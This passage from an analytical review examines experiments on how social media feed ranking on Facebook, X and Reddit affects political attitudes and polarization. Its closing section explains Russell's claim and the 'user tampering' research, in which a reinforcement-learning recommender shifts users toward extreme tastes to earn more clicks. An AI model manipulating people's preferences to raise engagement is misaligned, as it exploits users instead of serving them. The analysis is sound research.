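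The criticism weakens the claim that ranking protects people from untrustworthy news more than it weakens the finding about attitudes. If the emergency measures reduced untrustworthy news in the ranked feed, they widened that difference between the two feeds, and people's attitudes still did not detectably differ. But because the experiment tested a ranked feed under unusual restrictions, it cannot show how Facebook's ordinary ranking affected people in the years before those restrictions.

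### Switching ranking on and off on X

All the participants in the Meta study had been using ranked feeds, so the researchers could only take ranking away. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could also introduce it. X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following", so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without the company's cooperation. X's ranked feed changes the order of posts and also adds posts from accounts that the user does not follow.

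The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 of them completed a first survey, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds. An average of seven weeks later, 4,965 completed a second survey, which added questions about policy and current events. They received $2.50 for using their assigned feed and completing the second survey. The sample was 46% Democrat, 32% independent and 21% Republican, with an average age of about 50.

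Before the study, 76% of the participants used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The random assignment therefore created two experiments. Among those who started with the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 stayed. Among those who started with the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed.

Gauthier and colleagues combined related questions into indices and compared results between the people they had asked to switch and those they had asked to stay. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the paper's text reports them. Positive numbers for political attitudes mean more conservative positions.

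| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00, not significant |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01, not significant |
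| All attitudes on policy and current news | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

An effect of 0.12 s.d. would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 25% thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 41% instead of 33%. These differences are noticeable for seven weeks of a changed setting on one app, but they are uncertain because only 1,206 people took part in this half of the study. The interval for the combined index excludes zero, but it ranges from well below 0.1 s.d. to almost twice the estimate.

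The combined index matters because it tests all the questions about policy and current news together, which prevents anyone from picking out the few answers that happened to differ.

Switching ranking off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. This half of the study was three times as large as the other, which makes its null result more informative. The estimate for the combined index was 0.017 s.d., which, with the reported P value of 0.45, implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been about −0.12, far outside that interval. The result for X in 2023 was similar to the one for Facebook in 2020.

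Neither switch changed people's party allegiance or how warmly they felt towards each side, which fits the common view that such loyalties are more rigid than opinions about the news. Opinions shifted mostly among Republicans and independents, although the researchers warn that the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. According to laSexta's *El algoritmo de X empuja a los usuarios a posiciones políticas*, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers, told the news agency SINC that people are easier to persuade when they are already well disposed towards a message. So the ranked feed moved part of its audience in a conservative direction, with no clear sign that it moved the rest the other way.

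More than a thousand people dropped out between the surveys, and those who had to change their feed setting were slightly more likely to leave. This could distort the comparison if, for example, annoyed liberals dropped out of the ranked feed group. The researchers recalculated the effects under extreme assumptions about who had left (Lee bounds) and concluded that dropouts did not explain the results.

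### What the ranked feed showed and whom people followed

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Gauthier and colleagues used a language model to label the posts, with human checks on its accuracy, so that they could compare what the same person would see under each setting.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
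|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

After adjusting for differences between users and survey rounds, the researchers estimated that the ranked feed contained 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed. The ranked feed also favoured posts that were already popular. Its median post had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed.

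The decline in news is much larger than the tilt towards conservatives. Liberal posts were roughly twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, as expected in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Activists on both sides gained a similar number of places, although conservatives gained more in proportion because they started with fewer. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political posts Democrats saw, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% of those Republicans and independents saw. Yet the Republicans and independents were the ones whose opinions changed, so the amount of conservative material alone cannot explain who changed their minds.

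The researchers attribute these results to the ranked feed changing whom people followed. Among participants who shared their X account names, those who had switched from the chronological to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists than those who had stayed, by 0.18 standard deviations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.32). They did not follow a larger number of liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching off the ranked feed made no significant difference to the kinds of accounts people followed, as they kept the ones they had.

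Following an activist brings that person's posts into the chronological feed as well. After seven weeks with ranking switched on, people's chronological feeds had a share of posts from conservative accounts 9 percentage points higher than the feeds of those who had never switched. The two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference in the survey before the experiment. This is the most direct evidence that ranking had an effect that the chronological setting would not remove. It is also among the weakest, since only 599 people ran the extension at the end. If a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the whole sample, the comparison involves about 150 people.

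The study does not show that following activists changed people's opinions. People's follows and opinions both changed after the switch, and posts they saw without following anyone may have persuaded them. Seeing less news is another possible cause. But when ranking was switched off, posts from liberal and conservative news outlets both increased, and attitudes did not change. That counts against a shortage of news as the sole cause, at least if a few weeks of extra news are enough to reverse its effects.

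### From the people assigned to the people who complied

The effects above are intention-to-treat, so they include participants who used the other feed anyway. In the second survey, 85.4% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The figure was 89.2% where the researchers could check with the browser extension.

To find the effect on people who actually used the feed they were given, known as compliers, one has to account for non-compliance in both groups. Suppose that 85.4% complied in each. Then 85.4% of the people assigned to the ranked feed used it, but so did the 14.6% of the chronological group who ignored their instructions. Assignment therefore changed the feed of only 70.8% of people. The others would have used the same feed whichever group they were in, so assignment should not have affected them. The whole difference between the groups must come from the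 compliers:

effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in use of the ranked feed

= 0.124 ÷ (0.854 − 0.146) ≈ 0.175 s.d.

Dividing by 0.854 would give 0.145, which is too low because it treats everyone in the chronological group as having avoided the ranked feed. With the higher compliance rate from the extension, the correct method gives about 0.16. These figures are all approximate, since compliance may have differed among people who started on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues estimated the effect on compliers using regressions based on the same logic, and described the results as very similar to the intention-to-treat effects.

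The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that being assigned to a feed affects opinions only by changing which feed a person uses. This would be false if, say, the instruction itself made people think harder about politics. The second is that nobody would always do the opposite of what the researchers asked. Both assumptions are plausible here. Partial compliance is a third difficulty, because someone who used the assigned feed "most of the time" still saw the other one occasionally. The results barely changed when the researchers counted only "always" as full compliance and gave "most of the time" half weight.

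The intention-to-treat effect and the effect on compliers both apply to people who started on the chronological feed. Adjusting for compliance therefore does not give an estimate for the 76% who were already using the ranked feed.

### Why switching off need not undo switching on

Switching off a ranked feed may not reverse any change in opinion it caused, because users may keep following accounts they found through it. For example, a hypothetical user follows 100 accounts, 10 of which belong to activists. She switches to a ranked feed, which shows her posts from strangers, and over two months she follows 10 more activists. If she then returns to a chronological feed, the strangers' posts disappear, but she still follows all 20 activists, who now make up 18% of the accounts she follows, up from 10%.

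An experiment that begins after someone has used a ranked feed for some time compares that feed with a chronological feed that ranking has already altered, so it measures only what ranking adds now. To measure ranking's effect since she began using it, researchers would need to know whom she would have followed and what she would have thought without it. The Meta study and the switch-off half of the X study both measure the current effect. Their null results are good evidence that a few weeks or months without ranking do not change established users' attitudes, but they do not show that ranking never affected those users.

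Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents in 2021, raised this objection when the Meta study appeared. She argued that by the autumn of 2020, thousands of users had already joined very large groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed too. According to Stars and Stripes (2023), she also noted that Meta had introduced some of its most aggressive election protections in the months before the vote. The X result makes her first argument more credible, but nobody has shown that it holds for Facebook. The Meta study had no group that switched from a chronological to a ranked feed. Facebook's feed has also drawn more on friends' posts and less on strangers' than X's has, so it may have fewer chances to change whom people follow.

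The asymmetry on X has another possible explanation. The ranked feed is the default, so the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older than the others, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and they used X more often and more for news. People like this may be unusually easy for a ranked feed to influence, while the feed may have had no effect on the other 76%, either when they first used it or when they gave it up. The experiment would then show the same asymmetry even if ranking had no lasting effect on most users.

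The researchers tested this in two ways. First, they gave more weight to participants who resembled the other group, so that the two groups matched in their social and demographic characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. Second, they used each person's characteristics to predict which feed that person would start with. If those characteristics explained the asymmetry, people predicted to start with the chronological feed should also have responded more strongly, but they did not. These tests make age, education or habits of use a less likely explanation, but they cannot rule out unmeasured traits. Gauthier and colleagues mention one such trait, a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

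The raw averages give some support to the idea of a lasting effect. Among people who had used the ranked feed before and throughout the study, 23% thought the Trump investigations unacceptable and 41% had a negative view of Zelensky. Seven weeks of ranking took the former chronological users from 20% to 25% on the first question and from 33% to 41% on the second. This brought them close to the long-standing users of the ranked feed, as we would expect if ranking shifts people once and the shift persists. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to these two groups, which may have ended up similar for other reasons.

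Because the ranked feed was the default, many of the people on the chronological feed had presumably used it before opting out, so the study may not have captured their first exposure to it. If the ranked feed's effects always lasted, some should already have been present when the study began. Perhaps these users had left too early to be affected, or the algorithm had changed since, or the effects fade over months. Seven weeks of data are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

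Accounts of the study sometimes omit this gap. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. The researchers assigned no one to switch ranking on and then off again, so they inferred persistence from the accounts people followed and from the null result in the other half of the study. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) says the asymmetry was "very surprising at first", which suggests the explanation came after the result. The explanation may well be correct, but it needs its own test. Researchers could give chronological users a ranked feed for two months, return a random half of them to the chronological one, and survey everyone again some months later. A study of people who had just opened their first account would reveal more about the majority, because it would begin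 before participants had chosen a feed or followed anyone.

The X experiment is evidence of influence, and it means the Meta study can't serve as a general refutation of the weak-control thesis. Steering is harder to establish because it requires a consistent effect across groups, places and years. The experiment also shows that users' own choices may contribute to the effect. The algorithm shows someone an activist's posts, and that person decides to follow the activist and keeps following them after the algorithm is switched off. Supporters of the institutional account can cite the user's decision, while their opponents can reply that people without the ranked feed made it less often.

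A rule requiring platforms to offer a chronological feed would probably do little in the short run to change the opinions of people who already use a ranked one. Making the chronological feed the default for new accounts might do more, although neither experiment tested that.

### Independent reservations and later evidence

Four researchers who were not involved in the X study assessed it for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). All considered it rigorous, and their reservations were mainly about how widely the findings apply. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism at the University of Navarra, noted that a seven-week experiment cannot show the effects of years of exposure, and that an effect in other countries is still a hypothesis. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University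 of Madrid, said that X's algorithm changes constantly, so the results could be different today. She added that the study covers only frequent users and does not show how the algorithm would affect someone new to the platform.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the algorithm promotes whatever attracts attention, which in this case happened to be more conservative content, and that the conservative shift in attitudes is a by-product. The same design could favour the left elsewhere. This interpretation is reasonable and fits a feed that targets engagement rather than opinion, but the experiment does not establish it. Researchers who see only what a feed shows cannot tell whether conservative posts rose because users reacted to them more or because the company gave them an advantage for some other reason.

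Other evidence from X points in a similar direction but comes from weaker designs. Theo Serlin, a political economist at King's College London, told Straight Arrow News (*Social media like X changes your politics*) that people who had used Twitter before Elon Musk bought it later became more conservative relative to people who had not. His research does not isolate the algorithm, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. According to the same article, Sky News found far more right-wing than left-wing posts in British users' feeds, even those of left-leaning users. This is evidence about what users in a second country saw, but it does not show whether their opinions changed.

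In August 2026, the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published a study of 715 American users of X. The study found that the algorithm favours posts that provoke anger, and that reactions, especially replies, make such posts more visible, according to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026). The pattern was stronger for Democrats, according to the headline of Bonk (2026), *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. The study did not repeat the 2023 experiment, in which Democrats' opinions hardly moved. If both findings hold, the users whose feeds gain the most anger are not the ones whose opinions shift most, although the feed may have changed in the three years between the studies.

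Experiments that switch the whole algorithm on or off cannot explain why opinion shifts. On X, turning the algorithm on adds posts from strangers, moves popular posts up, removes more than half of the news and gives activists more space. Any of these changes could have caused the shift in opinion, and some could have worked against it. To separate their effects, researchers have to leave ranking on and change one thing it promotes.

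## Experiments that change what a feed promotes

A re-ranking experiment leaves ranking on but changes how much it promotes one kind of post, such as posts from political allies or posts that attack the other party. Researchers can move that kind of post up for some people and down for others to test whether the feed steers people in a particular direction as well as filtering what they see.

The comparison is also closer to the choice companies face. Facebook is unlikely to abandon ranking, but it has repeatedly changed what its ranking favours.

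### Fewer like-minded sources and fewer reshares

During the 2020 election, the collaboration between Meta and outside academics also ran two experiments of this kind. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one of them, which tested the popular theory that feeds polarize people by putting them in echo chambers, where they hear mostly from those who agree with them. The median American adult on Facebook got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

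The experiment covered 23,377 users and ran for the same three months as the chronological-feed study. For the treatment group, Facebook ranked all content from like-minded sources lower, which reduced its share of the feed to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The treated users also saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. But the posts that replaced the like-minded content came mostly from sources without a clear political leaning, and people became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

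The researchers preregistered eight attitudes to test, publicly recording them before seeing the data. None changed measurably, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but not smaller ones. The change in political material was also small. Political posts made up about 7% of the median user's feed, and the experiment cut the share of like-minded posts of all kinds by 17.5 percentage points. If politics was as common among those posts as elsewhere, the cut in like-minded political posts amounted to little more than 1% of the feed.

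The other experiment, by Guess and colleagues, reduced reshares, which are posts passed on from another account. The result is in the paper's title, *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023). *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists this experiment, along with the like-minded-source and chronological-feed studies, as having no effect on polarization.

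### Changing a feed without the platform's permission

Few researchers can run experiments like these. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes partnerships with platforms as rare and highly selective, and notes that companies seldom disclose their own experiments. One way to run an experiment without a partnership is to use a browser extension, a small program that participants add to Chrome or a similar browser.

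When someone opens X in a browser, X's server sends a batch of posts to the page. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and forwards the text to the researchers' server, where software scores each post. The server then reorders the posts, sometimes adding or removing a few, and the extension passes the result to the page. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the control group's posts also went through the researchers' server but were returned unchanged. That server held every batch for half a second, so that a difference in feed speed between groups could not explain the results.

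The extension usually works with about 50 posts at a time. It can demote any of them, but it has no access to the thousands of other posts the platform might have sent. Stray and colleagues also left advertisements and uncaptioned photographs and videos in place.

The extension does not work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. Stray and colleagues recruited only people who reported doing at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Even these participants averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites where the extension worked. About half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media in total, so the platforms still arranged most of what they saw. A change that also covered phones would probably have a larger effect, but there is no reliable way to calculate how much larger, because the effect may not grow in proportion to the time spent.

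Condom-Tibau and colleagues recommend open platforms such as Bluesky, which let outsiders build feeds that run inside the service. Using such platforms would remove some of these limits, although results from Bluesky's users might not apply to Facebook's.

### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to change how much political hostility people saw on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. The details below come from an earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (2024).

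The researchers used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer. Their feeds stayed the same for three days. For the next seven, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, while a separate experiment added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 in short surveys that appeared between posts and in a survey the day after the experiment. The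 table gives differences from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
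| Anger while scrolling | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

This is the clearest evidence so far that a feed can steer people's feelings. They shifted in opposite directions depending on whether hostility rose or fell, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In 2023, by contrast, switching on X's algorithm shifted opinions mostly among Republicans and independents. Participants in the re-ranking experiment are also unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74.2% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

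The effects on next-day warmth are uncertain because each interval comes close to zero. They are more convincing together, since two separate experiments would rarely both produce effects this large in the predicted directions by chance. It is harder to explain why the effects were about equal, when the first experiment removed nearly all hostile posts and the second increased their number by less than a quarter. Perhaps unfamiliar posts from other people's feeds affected participants more than the usual ones, or perhaps the true effects differ and the samples were too small to show it.

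The changes in anger and sadness appeared only while people were scrolling, not in the next day's survey. No later survey tested whether the change in warmth lasted. The researchers excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened, so the results apply to people who already see a good deal of politics.

The experiment shows that whoever sets the ranking can change how people feel about their political opponents, but the researchers, not X, chose what to promote. Whether X's own ranking increases hostility depends partly on whether hostile posts attract more engagement. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that is right, a feed that ranks posts by engagement would spread hostility mainly because it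 shows people more political posts of every kind.

It is premature to conclude that a platform could demote hostile posts at little cost. The researchers take the lack of a significant change in how much people used X as a sign that it could, but the differences in resharing were large in proportion. People reshared 0.46% of posts instead of 0.74% when hostile posts were moved down, and 1.07% instead of 0.52% when hostile posts were added. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a company would want a bigger experiment before assuming that both were due to chance.

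### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested more ranking algorithms on more people for longer. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, chose three with the help of expert judges and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit to one of the five algorithms or to a control group with ordinary feeds. Each of the five groups had roughly 1,300 to 1,450 members, and the control group had about 2,700.

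The researchers' own two rankings used classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that partly funded this half of the work. These classifiers are built to detect "bridging" qualities, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One ranking moved up posts and comments with these qualities, and the other also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage. The remaining three rankings added posts from outside the user's feed. The table gives each ranking's effect on polarization and reported experiences in standard deviations, and on time spent on X in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

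| Ranking | What it did | Polarization | Quality of experiences | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved hostile ones down | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
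| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

The experiment ran for about six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The last survey came in January, three to four and a half months after most of the changes began. The interval varied because some rankings started a month later than others. The researchers compared the change in each person's answers since the first survey with the change in the control group's.

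With all five rankings combined, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (95% interval from almost zero to 0.05). The measure combines warmth towards each party with how comfortable people are having friends in it. The fall was about the same for Democrats as for everyone else.

Two more of the ten preregistered outcomes changed. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Knowledge of the news did not improve, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

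This result is compatible with the earlier null results from Meta. An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is less than a quarter of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so their study could easily have missed one of this size. The new result is evidence of weak influence. Its whole interval is below 0.1 standard deviations, so the effect would not count if the two sides had agreed in advance that effects under that size do not matter.

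### How large a change of 1.5 degrees is

Participants rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other on the 100-point scale, and the new rankings narrowed this gap by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past four decades, which gives

1.5 degrees ÷ 0.6 degrees a year = 2.5 years

of average growth in polarization. Piccardi and colleagues make a similar comparison and arrive at about three years.

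A small change looks large when expressed in years because the trend is slow. The standard deviation of the gap is 35 degrees, so 1.5 degrees is only about 0.04 standard deviations. The estimate is also less certain than the one for the combined measure. Its 95% interval runs from a reduction of 3.0 degrees to an increase of 0.1, so the equivalent in years could be anything from five to none, and the result is not significant at the 5% level.

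The comparison also doesn't show that the old rankings caused the 2.5 years of polarization that the new ones reversed. Polarization was growing long before Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, and a better feed can reduce hostility that parties and broadcasters caused. If whatever drives the trend continued, the gap would return to its old size after two and a half years, unless the benefits of the new rankings kept growing.

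Stray and colleagues call the change sustainable because a platform could run the new rankings indefinitely. They also suspect that the effect had levelled off by the end of the experiment, since in the industry's experience users take about three months to adjust to a change in an algorithm. That may hold for how much people use a platform, but attitudes towards a political party could take longer to settle, or could drift back.

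They also describe their 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. But Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, while the Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured the gap in warmth between the two parties, which narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own. If that cooling accounted for half the change, warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of the earlier effect. Some of that difference may be because the Challenge tested milder changes to the feed on people who saw less politics.

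### Many outcomes, pooled rankings and missing participants

A study that tests many outcomes can find some effects by chance. If ten outcomes were independent and the rankings affected none of them, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The chance of three or more would be only about 1%, so the Prosocial Ranking Challenge probably found something real, though not necessarily in all three of its findings. The strictest common correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes, which here gives 0.5%, or 0.005. The decline in reported experiences passes this test, with a P value of about 0.002, but the fall in polarization, at about 0.02, does not. The correction is very strict for an outcome that was central to the study from the start, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar effect, but the polarization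 finding still needs to be replicated.

The researchers had also preregistered pooling the five rankings, which gave them a large enough group to detect a small average effect. The average is evidence about whether well-meant changes to a feed reduce polarization in general, not about which change a platform should adopt. Two rankings had significant effects individually, but picking the best performers after seeing the results tends to exaggerate their effects. The researchers could not distinguish the effect of the ranking that also demoted hostile posts from the effect of the one that only promoted constructive posts. All five estimates point towards less polarization, but they are not independent confirmations because the rankings share one control group. If that group became slightly more polarized by chance, every ranking would look better.

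Pooling results can hide differences in how each ranking affected time spent on the platforms. Stray and colleagues report an average increase of 0.32 minutes a day on X, roughly a tenth of the time people spent there. But Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute, and a simple average of the five rankings gives an increase of only about 0.13 minutes. The pooled figures for all three platforms are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankings alone, so the reported increase seems mainly to describe those two.

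Many participants also dropped out. About 17,000 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 of those completed the last survey. The preregistered plan had allowed for as many as 12,000. Departures in the first week do little to bias the comparison because the researchers didn't change any feeds for at least two weeks after sign-up, so nobody who left that early was reacting to a new ranking.

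Later departures could be more serious. If extra news drove away the angriest partisans, for example, the people who remained would look less polarized even if nobody had changed. Treated and untreated participants completed at least one of the two later surveys at almost the same rate, about 53%. Different kinds of people could still have stayed in each group, so the researchers also checked whether background, social media use and initial polarization predicted completion differently in the two groups, and found that they did not. This makes a serious bias unlikely, although traits that nobody measured could still have differed. The sample is still unusual, because fewer than 4% of the more than 250,000 people who began the screening survey ended up in the study.

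### Engagement and what users say they want

Companies could defend engagement ranking by saying that it gives people what they want. Smitha Milli and colleagues examined this defence on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Stray and colleagues report that the study found users felt angry or sad when viewing the political tweets Twitter recommended to them. This is a reason to doubt that engagement measures satisfaction, but not a decisive one, because people may want to read about a war or a scandal that upsets them.

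The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives another reason for doubt. People whose feeds challenged political stereotypes spent more time on X but reported worse experiences on social media. The experience measure also covers Facebook and Reddit, where the same people spent less time, so it does not prove that they enjoyed X less. The result still shows that measuring time on a site is a poor substitute for asking people about their experience.

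The result also suggests that commercial pressure doesn't always force platforms to promote hostility. The ranking that demoted hostile posts had one of the two largest effects on polarization, and people spent more time on X with it, with no significant decline in their reported experiences. On Facebook, the same ranking reduced time spent by 0.37 minutes a day, or about 7%. X might therefore be able to reduce hostility without losing any of its audience, while Facebook would have to accept a small loss.

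What users say they want from a feed depends on how someone asks them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu et al., 2026), 400 people described their ideal Bluesky feed in writing. Many left out choices that mattered to them, such as how much sarcasm they would tolerate in a humorous feed. A language model then interviewed some of them about such details and built a second feed from their answers. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the second feed, 29% preferred the one built from their own description and 23% were neutral. Among people who revised their description without an interview, preferences split almost evenly. A platform that ranked posts by stated preferences would therefore still have to decide which questions to ask.

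## Whether recommenders change what users want

In the re-ranking experiments, researchers chose what the feed would promote. Russell claims that software can change people without being told to, because changed users click more. In his Reith Lectures, he said the software learned to modify users' minds to make them easier to predict, whereas its designers had expected it to maximize clicks by showing people more of what they already liked. He added, in a passage that New Statesman quotes, that "users with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable".

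Predictability matters because the software shows a predictable user fewer posts she doesn't want. Suppose someone wants football on half of her visits and politics on the other half, and nothing in her record shows which she wants on a given visit. The software will pick the wrong topic half the time. If she comes to want politics on every visit, it will always pick the right one, even though she likes politics no more than she used to like football.

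### What the argument assumes

Russell's argument works only if all of the following are true:

- The software counts later engagement as well as the next click.
- Some tastes produce more engagement than others.
- What people see can move them towards those tastes.
- The extra engagement outweighs whatever the platform loses during the shift.
- The software can detect the connection between a post it shows today and clicks that come much later.

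The last of these is the hardest to meet. Any one post probably changes a person's tastes very little, while the news, the season and her mood change what she clicks on from day to day. A system can also gain clicks faster by better serving the tastes she already has. It could therefore have an incentive to change its users' tastes but never detect it.

The conclusion that feeds radicalize people also requires the most profitable tastes to be politically extreme, so Russell sensibly hedges with "seemed." An obsession with model trains may be as predictable as an extreme ideology, in which case the same mechanism would narrow users' interests without making them more radical.

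### When it pays to shift a user

A hypothetical user with moderate political tastes at first clicks on 30% of moderate posts and 10% of extreme ones. Each extreme post she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next one by one percentage point, until that chance reaches 60%. Her click rate on moderate posts stays at 30%.

Software that counts only the next click compares 30% with 10% and shows her a moderate post. Nothing has changed when it makes the next comparison, so it goes on showing moderate posts. Software that counts clicks over the next hundred posts compares two totals. Until her chance of clicking reaches 60%, a run of n extreme posts brings

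expected clicks = 0.10 × n + 0.01 × n(n − 1)/2

while n moderate posts bring 0.30 × n.

| Number of posts | Expected clicks, moderate posts only | Expected clicks, extreme posts only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 41 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 30.0 | 47.25 |

The recommender that looks a hundred posts ahead shows the user extreme posts from the start, although she dislikes them at first. It gets about two fewer clicks than the other recommender over the first 20 posts, makes up the difference by the 41st, and finishes with over 50% more clicks.

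The result depends on how easily she changes. The two totals are equal at

n = 1 + 2 × (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (shift per post)

If each extreme post raised her chance of clicking by only 0.2 percentage points, shifting her would take 201 posts to benefit the platform, so software that planned only a hundred posts ahead would not do it. Over a hundred posts, shifting her benefits the platform only if each extreme post raises that chance by more than about 0.4 points. In the original example, the platform would also lose by the strategy if more than about 36% of such users quit for good at the first extreme post.

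Software that optimizes only for the next click can also change what she wants. Most recommenders occasionally show something unusual to find out whether a user likes it. Suppose one post in ten is an extreme post shown for this purpose. After 210 posts she has seen 21 extreme ones, and her chance of clicking on the next extreme post is 31%. That is now higher than her chance of clicking on a moderate one, so the software switches to extreme posts permanently. It has changed what she wants without any incentive to do so. Evidence that a recommender changed people's tastes would therefore not prove that Russell's mechanism was responsible, and a rule against optimizing beyond the next click would not prevent every such change.

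### What the simulations show

The usual way to make software look ahead is reinforcement learning, which trains it by trial and error to maximize total reward over a long series of actions. The discount factor sets how much future rewards count. At 0, only the next click matters, while at 0.99, a click a hundred posts away counts about 37% as much as a click now.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for what Russell describes. They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the pictures. The software's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Later clicks thus depend on interests that the records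 do not contain, and the articles may in turn change those interests. This gives the software a path to reward that runs through the user's mind:

post shown → user's interests → later clicks → reward

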